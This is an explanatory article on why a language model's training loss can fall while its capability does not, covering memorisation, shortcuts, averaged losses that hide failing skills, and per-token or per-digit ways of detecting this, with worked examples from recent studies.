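# When training loss falls but capability does not: causes, measurement and detection

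## What training loss measures, and what counts as learning

Training loss is the average penalty for a model's wrong or unsure predictions on its training data, and training works by reducing it. Developers want a low loss because it usually goes with capability, the ability to do a stated task on new inputs. But loss can fall while the model remains unable to do the task. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to multiply four-digit numbers. Its loss on the easiest digits of the answer soon fell almost to zero, and it eventually got about 81% of all digits right, but it got the whole product right only about 1% of the time. Those figures had not changed after 60 passes through the training data.

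### A single training step

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

In one training step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and computes a penalty. It then works out the gradient: for each parameter, how fast the penalty would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. Finally it shifts every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the penalty. In the simplest version of the method,

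new value = old value − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the shift, is small; Bai and colleagues used 0.00005. The program then moves on to the next batch and repeats the step, often many thousands of times. One full pass through the training data is an epoch.

The gradient in this loop depends only on the penalty, not on whether the model learns multiplication or any other skill. Storing one answer therefore counts as much as building a method of calculation if both changes lower the penalty by the same amount.

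### Cross-entropy, with an example

For language models the usual penalty is cross-entropy, which also goes by the name log-perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{text before } x_i)$$

Here N is the number of tokens the model has to predict, x_i is the correct token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

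Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token and the model is given "I", it has three tokens left to predict. If it assigns probabilities of 0.10 to "really", 0.60 to "like" and 0.05 to "chocolate" (invented figures), the penalties are −ln 0.10 = 2.30, −ln 0.60 = 0.51 and −ln 0.05 = 3.00. Their sum is 5.81, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.94 nats. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 6.9, which means the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

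The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each correct token. If further training raises the probability of "like" from 0.60 to 0.95, the loss drops from 1.94 to 1.78, even though "like" was already the model's top prediction.

A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 8,192 has a loss of ln 8,192, or 9.01 nats. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that the loss of Pythia 160M, a small open model, on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 after 1,000 training steps to 2.68 after 10,000. This is a fall in perplexity from about 42 to about 15.

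These figures can be compared only when they are measured under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that splitting text into tokens differently, or using a different data set, gives a different score. Outside language, the loss formula may also change. For example, when a robot is trained to copy a person, the loss can be the average distance between the movements the model predicts and those the person made, which is not on the same scale as cross-entropy.

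### Training data, held-out data and data of a different kind

Which data the loss is computed on matters just as much. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) describes a robot experiment that includes all the cases. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations in which a person steered a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, and trained several policies, the models that turn camera images into movements, on up to 200 of them. The other 25, taken evenly from the same recording batches, were kept out of training. They are held-out data of the same kind as the training data, and the loss on them is the held-out loss, or validation loss.

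Then Cowling ran the arm itself in ordinary room light, which was dimmer than the light in the recordings. This distribution shift had a large effect on one policy, which moved the arm at all in only 2 of 50 trials in the dim room, compared with 16 of 50 under brighter light. The 25 held-out recordings could not have shown this effect because they had the same lighting as the training data.

Text varies in subject, style and source, but evaluations of language models commonly report loss on one large held-out collection. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and computer code, so researchers don't have to assume that a good result on one kind of text extends to the others.

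The generalisation gap compares the model's loss on data it trained on with its loss on held-out data of the same kind:

$$\text{generalisation gap} = L_{\text{held-out}} - L_{\text{training}}$$

In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learns to tell plus signs from circles using only 12 noisy images, with 150 more held out. Training loss falls towards zero and training accuracy reaches 100%. Held-out loss falls to 0.456 at epoch 277, then rises to 0.573 by epoch 400, when held-out accuracy is 72.7%. The final gap between training and held-out loss is therefore close to 0.57 nats.

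A small gap between training and held-out accuracy does not prove that a model has learned, though. The multiplication model of Bai and colleagues got the whole product right about 1% of the time on both its training data and held-out data.

### Three places where progress can stop

Three links connect a lower training loss to a real ability: training loss to held-out loss, held-out loss to the score on a task, and that score to the ability it is meant to measure.

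Training loss diverges from held-out loss most easily when data are scarce. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a language model trained for 100 epochs on the same limited text. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose until the end of training as the model memorised the text. In Cowling's experiment, the models with the lowest training loss performed worst on the robot. They had been trained on only 12 demonstrations, which they fitted almost perfectly. One type of policy succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100.

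Held-out data remove that illusion, but held-out loss still measures prediction, and a task may require something else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a training run in which held-out loss kept falling or held steady while scores on two standard tests declined from about the midpoint of the run. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. The developers expected some of the warning signs to fade and let the run finish. Afterwards they traced its problems to several faults in the training design, including too little mathematics and code in the training text.

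Models with nearly equal losses can also score differently on benchmarks. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) compares seven versions of one language model after extra training on protein structures. Their final training losses on general text were within about 0.003 of each other, but their accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, differed by up to 3.7 percentage points.

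In Cowling's robot study, the policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position. The held-out error could not reveal this failure because every held-out recording showed a person moving the arm. Cowling scored the policies over different lengths of movement, so part of the ranking is unfair. However, two policies were scored over the same length, and with 200 demonstrations their held-out errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

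A high test score does not always show that a model has the ability being tested. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a very small language model on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", for example, it should give "she" a higher probability than "he". It did so on 94% of held-out test items by step 925, but on almost none by step 3,500, and the loss curve showed no trace of the change. Throughout, the model scored 100% on items such as "Tom cried because", where "he" is both the correct pronoun and the more common one in the training text. Anyone using a test with only boys' names would have wrongly concluded that the model still followed the rule. The collapse is limited to small models, and in the public Pythia family it had disappeared at 410 million parameters. The problem with the test applies to models of any size,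 because no test can distinguish a habit from a rule if both give the same answers on it.

### Memorisation, shortcuts and general rules

A model can get its training examples right using different methods, which give different answers to new inputs. Suppose a model learns to add two-digit numbers from examples that never require carrying.

A model has memorised a training example if it gets the example right only because the example was in its training data. A model that has only memorised its sums can do no better than guess at a new one. A shortcut is a cue or procedure that gives the right answer in the training data but is not the skill the model's developers want, and it fails when conditions change. Here the shortcut is to add each column separately, without carrying, and the general rule is ordinary addition with carrying.

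| New or old sum | Memorised answers | Columns without carrying | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45, in the training data | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 31 + 52, new, no carry | a guess | 83 | 83 |
| 47 + 38, new, with a carry | a guess | 75 (wrong) | 85 |

Memorised answers, the shortcut and the rule all give perfect results on the training data. Held-out sums of the same kind expose the memorised answers, but the shortcut still gets every sum right. Distinguishing the shortcut from the rule requires a different kind of sum, one with a carry.

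On randomly chosen two-digit sums, adding each column without carrying still gives the right answer 55% of the time, because the units digits add up to nine or less in 55 of the 100 possible pairs. *Learning to Execute* (2014), which studies a network that predicts the output of short computer programs, raises this concern about its own results. Its training and test data were of the same kind, so it was unclear how far the network relied on memory. The paper proposes finding out by using test data that differ greatly from the training data. It also mentions a hybrid strategy of memorising every two-digit sum, then adding longer numbers two digits at a time. People likewise combine memorisation with a general rule when they add on paper, recalling that 7 + 8 = 15 and then applying the rule for carrying.

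Pure memorisation is easy to produce. In a control experiment, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) replaced the answers to sums with random numbers, so there was no rule to learn. After 1,000 epochs, the model gave 87.8% of the training answers correctly, but its held-out accuracy never rose. Real addition and multiplication took far fewer epochs to learn, which is fair evidence that memorising answers is not always easier for a model than learning a rule when one is available.

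A model may also pass through one state on its way to another. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), a model learns to multiply a long number by a single digit, and its loss falls first on plain digit products, then where there is a carry, and last where one carry sets off another. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the middle of such a run can look like the shortcut in the table, even if the model moves past that shortcut with more training. Sometimes a model learns the general rule suddenly, long after it has fitted its training data, which researchers call grokking.

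In most training runs, held-out loss and capability improve together. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, relies on this connection when he proposes loss as a common yardstick for AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but notes that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later. In the less common runs where loss falls without a gain in capability, the loss curve can look just like that of a healthy run, so recognising the problem takes some other measurement.

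## How an average over many predictions hides a skill that is not improving

Training loss averages over every token the model predicts, so a skill counts for no more than the share of tokens it decides. Suppose a skill decides one token in 2,000, and the model has even odds on each of those tokens. Its loss on them is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it then masters the skill completely, that loss drops to zero, and the average falls by

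0.693 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.00035 nats.

The saving from mastering the skill is too small to notice on a loss curve. For comparison, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which tests a way to get more out of a small training set, reports loss improvements of 0.008 to 0.030 nats. Even the smallest is about 23 times as large as this saving.

The same weighting applies however one groups the tokens:

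$$\Delta L = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta L_k$$

Here w_k is the share of tokens in group k, and ΔL_k is the change in average loss within that group. A small group can get much worse without visibly affecting the overall average. Suppose a skill accounts for 1 in 2,000 tokens, and the model's probability for the correct answer on those tokens drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The loss on them rises by 1.61 nats, but the overall average rises by only 0.0008 nats, which ordinary progress on the other tokens easily offsets.

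Averaging also hides when the model learns particular things. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) follows the loss on individual tokens and finds that it tends to drop in one fairly sudden step, at widely different points in the run for different tokens. Averaging enough of these steps together gives a smooth curve.

### Naming the wrong person

Pythia 160M got worse at one task while its text loss fell from 3.73 to 2.68. Dahiya and Blondin gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". They compared the model's probabilities for the two names, so guessing would score 50%. At step 2,000, the model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 31.7% of the sentences, although its text loss had already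 dropped to 3.14. Its accuracy later recovered and ended close to 100%.

The error was smaller than the score suggests. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On almost 99% of prompts its top choice was some other word, so someone reading its output would hardly have noticed a problem with names.

The dip comes from two computations that develop at different times. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, moves information between positions in a text through components called attention heads. Early in training, some of Pythia's heads start copying names from earlier in the text into the prediction, and in these sentences they favour the repeated name. The dip lasts until another head learns to lower the repeated name's probability.

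Dahiya and Blondin tested the copying first. They used one set of prompts to pick out heads that seemed harmful. On different prompts, they replaced each of these heads' output at the last position with its average output on sentences that had no repeated name. This shifted the preference towards the correct name in all four models they tried. The correct name's odds against the repeated one more than doubled in the official 160M model and rose less in the other three. When they changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy names.

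To test the correction, they identified the attention head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished 160M model. This head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000, and 85% at step 3,000. They then transplanted only the finished head's parameters into the step-2,000 model, which raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the 160M, 410M and 1B models, the transplant closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early preference and the final one, so the late head is a large part of what the early model lacks, but not all of it.

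Nine other 160M runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting parameters, also fell below chance, to 27.7% on average. The larger 6.9B and 12B models scored 32.3% and 42.0% at step 2,000. However, a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects showed no comparable reversal.

Dahiya and Blondin also trained very small models on a toy task, in ten runs. Each example has three symbols. Usually all three are different and the answer is the third. In 2% to 10% of examples, the third symbol repeats the first and the answer is the second. In all ten runs, accuracy on these rare examples fell below chance.

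The toy task shows how the average loss can fall while a skill gets worse. Copying the last symbol is right at least 90% of the time, so learning to copy lowers the loss quickly, even though it gives exactly the wrong answer on the rare examples. Whether the text Pythia trained on has the same effect is still an open question.

### Multiplication, digit by digit

More training fixed Pythia's dip, but it didn't help the multiplication model of Bai and colleagues, which got most digits right but hardly any whole products. Whole-product accuracy is a strict measure, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, but the loss on each of the eight digits also shows that the model was stuck.

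The model learns the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, and eventually the hundreds, but it never learns the four digits from the thousands to the millions. By then only those four digits still produce a gradient, so all further training acts on them, yet their loss stays the same.

These digits are harder because they depend on more of the input. If a and b are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at zero, then digit k of the product is

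$$c_k = \Big(\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}\Big) \bmod 10$$

where r is the carry from the column to the right. The units digit needs a single product, a₀b₀. The thousands digit needs the four products in its own column and a carry that depends on six more. The leading digit also depends on everything before it, but a rough idea of the size of the two numbers goes a long way there.

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores for each output digit responded. In the failed model, the scores for the middle digits did not respond properly to earlier input digits that should have affected them. A network of the same size reached 100% accuracy when the researchers included worked steps in the training data and gradually removed them. Its first layer stored the products of pairs of digits, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed. The failed model had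 enough capacity for this method, but training on answers alone never led to it. A network with 12 layers instead of two failed in the same way.

The researchers then repaired the standard training with an auxiliary loss, a second penalty added to the usual one. At each digit of the answer, small read-outs attached to two attention heads had to predict the running sum, which is the quantity in brackets in the formula above. The total became

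$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda L_{\text{running sum}}$$

where λ sets the weight of the new term. The added penalty can fall as the model gets closer to the right running sum, even while the digit itself is still wrong. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. The repair works because someone already knew which intermediate result the task requires, and Bai and colleagues present it as specific to multiplication.

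*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their diagnosis. It argues that the long-range links come from writing the numbers as a single line of digits. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The two explanations are similar, because a language model does read its digits in a line. Under either explanation, measuring the loss on each digit shows where the model fails.

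In this experiment the average loss also gave some warning, because it stopped falling after about 13 epochs. Every multiplication has one right answer, so a loss that stays well above zero means the model is missing something. With ordinary text, nobody can predict every next word, so a developer cannot tell how much of the remaining loss comes from a missing skill.

### When some predictions improve and others get worse

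In the cases so far, the tokens that depend on the unlearned skill were few, or their loss did not improve. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) describe a more general effect in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and recorded the loss on individual tokens. Around step 5,000, the average loss suddenly began to fall much more slowly. They attribute this slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which the gradients of different tokens oppose one another, so a change that improves some predictions makes others worse.

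They measure the cancellation as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta \ell_i|}$$

where Δℓ_i is the change in loss on token i. D is zero if every token moves in the same direction and close to one if the changes almost cancel. For instance, if the loss on one token falls by 0.6 and the loss on another rises by 0.5, D is 1 − 0.1/1.1, or 0.91. If M is the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, the average loss changes by M × (1 − D).

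During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes the improvement ten times smaller. M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces it by only a further factor of 1.5. With the later values, the average loss improves by 0.025 nats per token. This is the difference between improvements worth about 0.26 nats per token and deteriorations worth about 0.24, both averaged over the whole text.

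Some predictions can therefore get worse while the average loss slowly falls. Some of these changes are only noise, since the loss on a token fluctuates during training, and Mircea and colleagues found less cancellation when they compared checkpoints further apart. Larger models also showed less cancellation after the slowdown. The study tracks tokens, not tasks, so it explains how a skill could decline while the average loss falls but doesn't give an example of one that did.

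*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) finds that when a model trains on the same data for many passes, its loss on predictable tokens quickly falls to near zero and stays there, while its loss on less predictable tokens rises.

### Stored facts in low-bit models

Developers sometimes save memory by storing each parameter in very few bits. In the extreme case of ternary weights, a parameter can take only three values. The usual measure of such a model's quality is how much higher its loss is than that of a full-precision version.

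Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested whether the average loss hides facts a model has not learned. They trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Because they had generated the biographies, they knew how much information these contained and could calculate from the loss how many bits of it a model had stored.

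At 10 million parameters, the ternary model's perplexity was 1.41 times that of a 16-bit model, which seems tolerable, but it had stored only 23.5% as many bits. At 25 million parameters, its perplexity was 1.58 times as high and it had stored 9% as many bits. At 50 million, it had stored about 6% as many, but by then the perplexity gap was also obvious, at 2.88 times.

Earlier in training, the two larger models had stored more, but then their scores collapsed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the learning rate. When they took 25-million-parameter models that had not yet collapsed and held them at a rate between 0.0001 and 0.0002, all eight runs collapsed. A schedule that passed quickly through this range avoided the collapse.

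The loss did rise at the collapse, by 0.14 to 0.19 nats. That is small next to the fall in the score, but hundreds of times larger than the 0.00035 nats in the opening example. Someone watching the run would have a fair chance of noticing the rise, but anyone who compared only the final losses of different models could easily mistake it for the increase that ternary weights normally cause.

It is less clear that the models lost any knowledge. Paudel and Sheshappanavar checked the collapsed 25-million-parameter models token by token and found that the whole increase in loss was on the birth month, which the ternary models had never learned. Guessing evenly among 12 months gives a loss of ln 12, or 2.48 nats. One model had a month loss of about 2.6 without the collapse, while a collapsed one had 7.2 because it had become confident in wrong answers. Its losses on the person's name, city, and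 day and year of birth had hardly changed.

The capacity score adds all six attributes before converting them into stored bits. The extra 4.6 nats on the month therefore subtract about 6.7 bits per person from what the model has learned about everything else, which made the damage look more widespread than it was. Paudel and Sheshappanavar accept that the amount of knowledge lost is unsettled, and another estimate of capacity shows no drop.

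The result at 10 million parameters is more reliable because that model did not collapse. With the better schedule, ternary models at 10, 25 and 50 million parameters all stored about a quarter as much factual knowledge as their 16-bit counterparts. So even if we exclude the collapse, low-bit training seems to reduce factual knowledge far more than one would expect from comparing final losses.

### A 1.2-trillion-token run

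*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows a similar problem in a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. Guide Labs, which trained the model, ran five benchmarks every 50 billion training tokens. The MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak and the WinoGrande score also declined, but scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, stayed near their best. Even an average over the benchmarks would therefore have hidden part of the decline.

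After the run, the team matched four warning signs with four causes.

| Warning sign | Cause the team identified |
|---|---|
| MMLU and WinoGrande declined from about the midpoint | Training hid too much of each passage from the model |
| Two parts of the model that should hold separate information began to overlap | Heavy hiding of text coincided with less use of the correct concept labels |
| Mathematics and code were weak | Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens were mathematics or code |
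| The model did not respond reliably when the team steered it through its built-in concepts | Training had never included steering |

Only the first cause explains the decline on MMLU and WinoGrande. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens in a passage. The team raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20% to 80% over the run. Both scores began to fall as the share passed roughly 50%, beyond which the model had little visible text to work with.

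The team had chosen this rising schedule after a trial on a smaller model, where it nearly tied with a schedule that drew the hidden share evenly from a fixed range. The rising schedule had very slightly lower validation loss, while the even one scored marginally higher on HellaSwag. Choosing the schedule by validation loss therefore helped cause the problem, which later did not show up in the loss.

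The main evidence for this explanation is the timing. The results of later training don't settle whether it is right, but they show that the choice of text affected the recovery. Another 10 billion tokens of training raised MMLU from 29.8% to 41.6% with a balanced mixture of text, but only to 30.3% with a code-only mixture.

The validation loss for this run was an average over every share of hidden tokens, from almost none to almost all. A separate loss for passages with few hidden tokens might have shown the decline sooner. The team did compute separate losses at nine shares when it studied how its smaller models scale.

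### Breaking the loss down

Splitting the loss by digit showed that the multiplication model was stuck, and splitting it by attribute showed what had happened to the low-bit models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts performance much less well on long texts than on short ones. Researchers who work on long documents therefore split the loss in a similar way, with a measure called LongPPL that counts only the tokens that depend on distant text.

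*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes how to select the tokens. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a nearby chunk of it. A token is selected if the full text clearly lowers its loss and the token is then reasonably easy to predict. According to the survey, perplexity on these tokens tracks performance on long documents well. However, ordinary perplexity, which averages over all tokens, also correlated with performance when researchers compared several modified versions of one base model.

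A token selection that suits one skill can be wrong for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used LongPPL to compare styles of step-by-step reasoning. LongPPL's rank correlation was 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the setting, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning texts were short, so correcting for distant context probably added little. Small subsets also give noisy results. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* leaves out documents with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores sometimes spiked.

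Even the loss on the right token can mislead. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M gave the correct name a probability of about 1.2%, a loss of 4.4 nats. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over some 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. The correct name had become far more likely since the start of training, but the repeated name had gained even more, so the error is visible only when the two names are compared.

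All of this assumes that someone knows which tokens to watch. If no one does, one option is to compare two models on every token and read the places where they differ most, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* does with the top 0.1% of positions. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) goes further and uses the training run itself to group examples. It splits each change in loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which the model's parameters moved, then groups the examples whose losses change together along the same direction.

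They tried this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, and grouping the split curves also isolated carrying, which nobody had labelled in advance. A person still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. The method detects sudden improvements, so it can't reveal a skill that the model never begins to learn, and someone has to think of that skill and test for it directly.

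## Memorisation: lowering the loss one example at a time

Memorising training examples one by one lowers the loss without improving a network's answers to new inputs. This is not always a fault, because a model has to memorise facts that no rule predicts, such as the capital of France. The lower loss misleads only people who take it as evidence of a more general ability.

### Networks that fit random labels

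In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and frogs. They first replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with random classes, so nothing in a picture could help predict its label.

The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images they got about 10% right, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. When one of them, a small Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters, was trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images but got between 86% and 89% of the test images right. Training accuracy was therefore the same whether the network had learned to recognise objects or had learned nothing transferable.

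This undermined the usual explanation of why networks generalise. Classical theory limits the possible generalisation gap by asking how well a type of model can fit coin flips. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the measure is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

where the σ_i are n coin flips and f ranges over all the functions the model could represent. If R is close to zero, the model cannot fit noise, so a good training score must come from a real pattern. If the model can fit any labels at all, R is 1 and the theory allows a gap of any size. As Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, recount, the random-label result made these bounds useless for practical networks, which nevertheless generalise well on true labels.

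The reason networks generalise is therefore not that they are too small to memorise. Regularisation (techniques that discourage a very close fit to the training data) could not be the whole explanation either, because the Inception network still got about 86% of test images right without it. The experiment showed that networks could memorise when the labels are real, and that training accuracy would look the same if they did, but it did not show that they do.

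### How a layer stores one example

The simplest case is a single layer that multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of parameters W to produce a score for each possible answer. With cross-entropy loss, one training step on one example changes the table by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(y - p)\,x^{\top}$$

Here η is the learning rate, p is the list of probabilities the model gave to the answers, and y is a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. When another input x′ arrives, this change adds

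$$\Delta W\,x' = \eta\,(y - p)\,(x \cdot x')$$

to the scores. The effect depends on the overlap x · x′. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, all +1 or −1 at random. An input's overlap with itself is 1,000, but its overlap with an unrelated input is typically only about 32 in either direction. The training step therefore raises the score of the correct answer when the same example comes back, and has about 3% as much effect on anything else. In this way the layer can store one answer while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

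The small overlaps add up. After 1,000 such steps that all affect the same score, the interference can be about as large as the stored signal, which limits how many examples a layer of a given size can hold.

Researchers call this kind of storage a Hebbian memory. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, argue that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which process each position in the text separately, naturally work this way. They calculated the parameters of such a layer directly from a list of facts, without gradient descent, and the layer could then supply those facts inside a transformer block. The number of parameters it needs to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because each fact picks one answer out of F possibilities, which takes log₂ F bits. The construction proves that a transformer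 can store facts one by one, but it is weaker evidence about how trained models arrange them.

Networks often learn a rule faster than they memorise individual answers. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on why networks generalise, draws on work by Saxe and Sodhani, who argue that when a network can solve a problem in several ways, the one it learns fastest tends to dominate. If 10,000 examples follow one rule, all of them push the parameters towards it in every epoch, but only one example pushes the network to store that example's answer.

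The factor y − p in the formula shrinks towards zero on examples the model already predicts well, so most of the remaining gradient comes from examples that the rule does not cover. If the network has spare capacity, it memorises these examples with further training. With random labels there is no rule to learn, so the network can lower the loss only by memorising.

Language models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with the beginnings of training passages and checked whether the models continued them word for word. The share of passages reproduced rose roughly log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length, so each doubling of, say, the number of copies increased the share by about the same amount.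 The pattern was less tidy across different families of models.

### How much a model can store

Memorisation is hard to measure in ordinary text because a model may predict a sentence well without having stored it. John Morris and colleagues avoided this problem in *How much can language models memorize?* (released in 2025, presented at ICML 2026) by training models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no patterns, so any improvement over guessing had to come from memory.

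If a data set has N tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of V, it contains N log₂ V bits of information. A model with a loss of L nats per token on that data still lacks N × L/ln 2 of those bits, so it has stored

$$\text{stored bits} = N\log_2 V - \frac{N L}{\ln 2}$$

As the researchers made the data set larger, this quantity rose and then levelled off. Dividing the plateau by the number of parameters gave a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

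A model with one million parameters has a capacity of 3.6 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 such tokens carries 704 bits, and the model can store about 5,100 sequences. If the training set contains more sequences than that, the training loss can no longer reach zero.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which training sets a network could memorise completely:

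| Model and training data | Information in the data | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 1.65 million parameters, random labels for 50,000 images | 0.17 million bits | 5.9 million bits | All of it, 36 times over |
| Language model, 1 million parameters, 10,000 random sequences | 7.0 million bits | 3.6 million bits | About half |
| Pythia 160M, about 300 billion tokens of ordinary text | 1.2 trillion bits | 576 million bits | About 0.05% |

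The Pythia row includes only the information the model cannot predict from general knowledge of language. At a loss of 2.68 nats per token, this is 2.68/ln 2 = 3.87 bits per token. The Inception row uses an estimate made for language models, but the margin is so wide that a large error would not matter.

Falling training loss is good evidence of learning when a model can memorise only a small part of its training data. Pythia can memorise so little of its training text that most of the fall in its loss must come from patterns that many passages share. The image network had enough capacity to memorise every label, so it could have reached the same loss without learning any patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger collections of text, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then stored less about particular examples as they began to generalise.

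Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) estimated a lower figure, about two bits per parameter, for facts about invented people that each appeared around 1,000 times in training. Their estimate is for structured facts rather than random tokens, so the two numbers need not agree. Both numbers measure storage, and a model may not be able to use what it has stored.

### Stored facts that a model cannot use

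An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), separates storing a fact from being able to answer a question about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. Finally, they tested whether it could answer the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies it had been trained on many times.

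When the training data contained a single biography of each person, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly. With the same facts and the same fine-tuning, but five versions of each biography that differed in wording and sentence order, it answered about 97% correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training simple read-outs on the model's internal state. When the model had been trained on fixed biographies, the read-outs could not recover a person's employer from the name alone. They could do so only after the model had processed the sentences that come before the employer in the biography. With a model trained on varied biographies, the name was enough.

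This fits the idea that a layer stores an answer under its input. In a fixed biography, the employer always follows the same birth date, city, university and major, so storing it under that passage lowers the loss just as much as storing it under the name. But a question contains the name without the passage. When the sentence order varies, the name is the only cue that always comes before the employer, so training favours connecting the two.

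Only some people's biographies needed varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li added a group of "celebrities" with many differently worded biographies, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from below 10% to more than 80%. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to store facts under names in general. Mixing questions into the first stage of training also raised accuracy on the held-out people, to about 87%. Real training text describes famous people in many ways, so the failure should matter most for specialised collections that state each fact once.

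In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li found that extraction has limits even with varied text. A model that could state a person's birth date could almost never name the person from the date and other details.

Zitong Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the practical remedy in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using Llama 3 8B, an open language model, and 265 articles and stories totalling 1.3 million tokens. Before further training, and without access to the texts, the model correctly answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about them. Training on the texts themselves left its accuracy at about 38%. Training on 455 million tokens that GPT-4 wrote about the people and things in the texts, and how they relate, raised it to 56%. GPT-4 scored about 51% without the texts, so its prior knowledge is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

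### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

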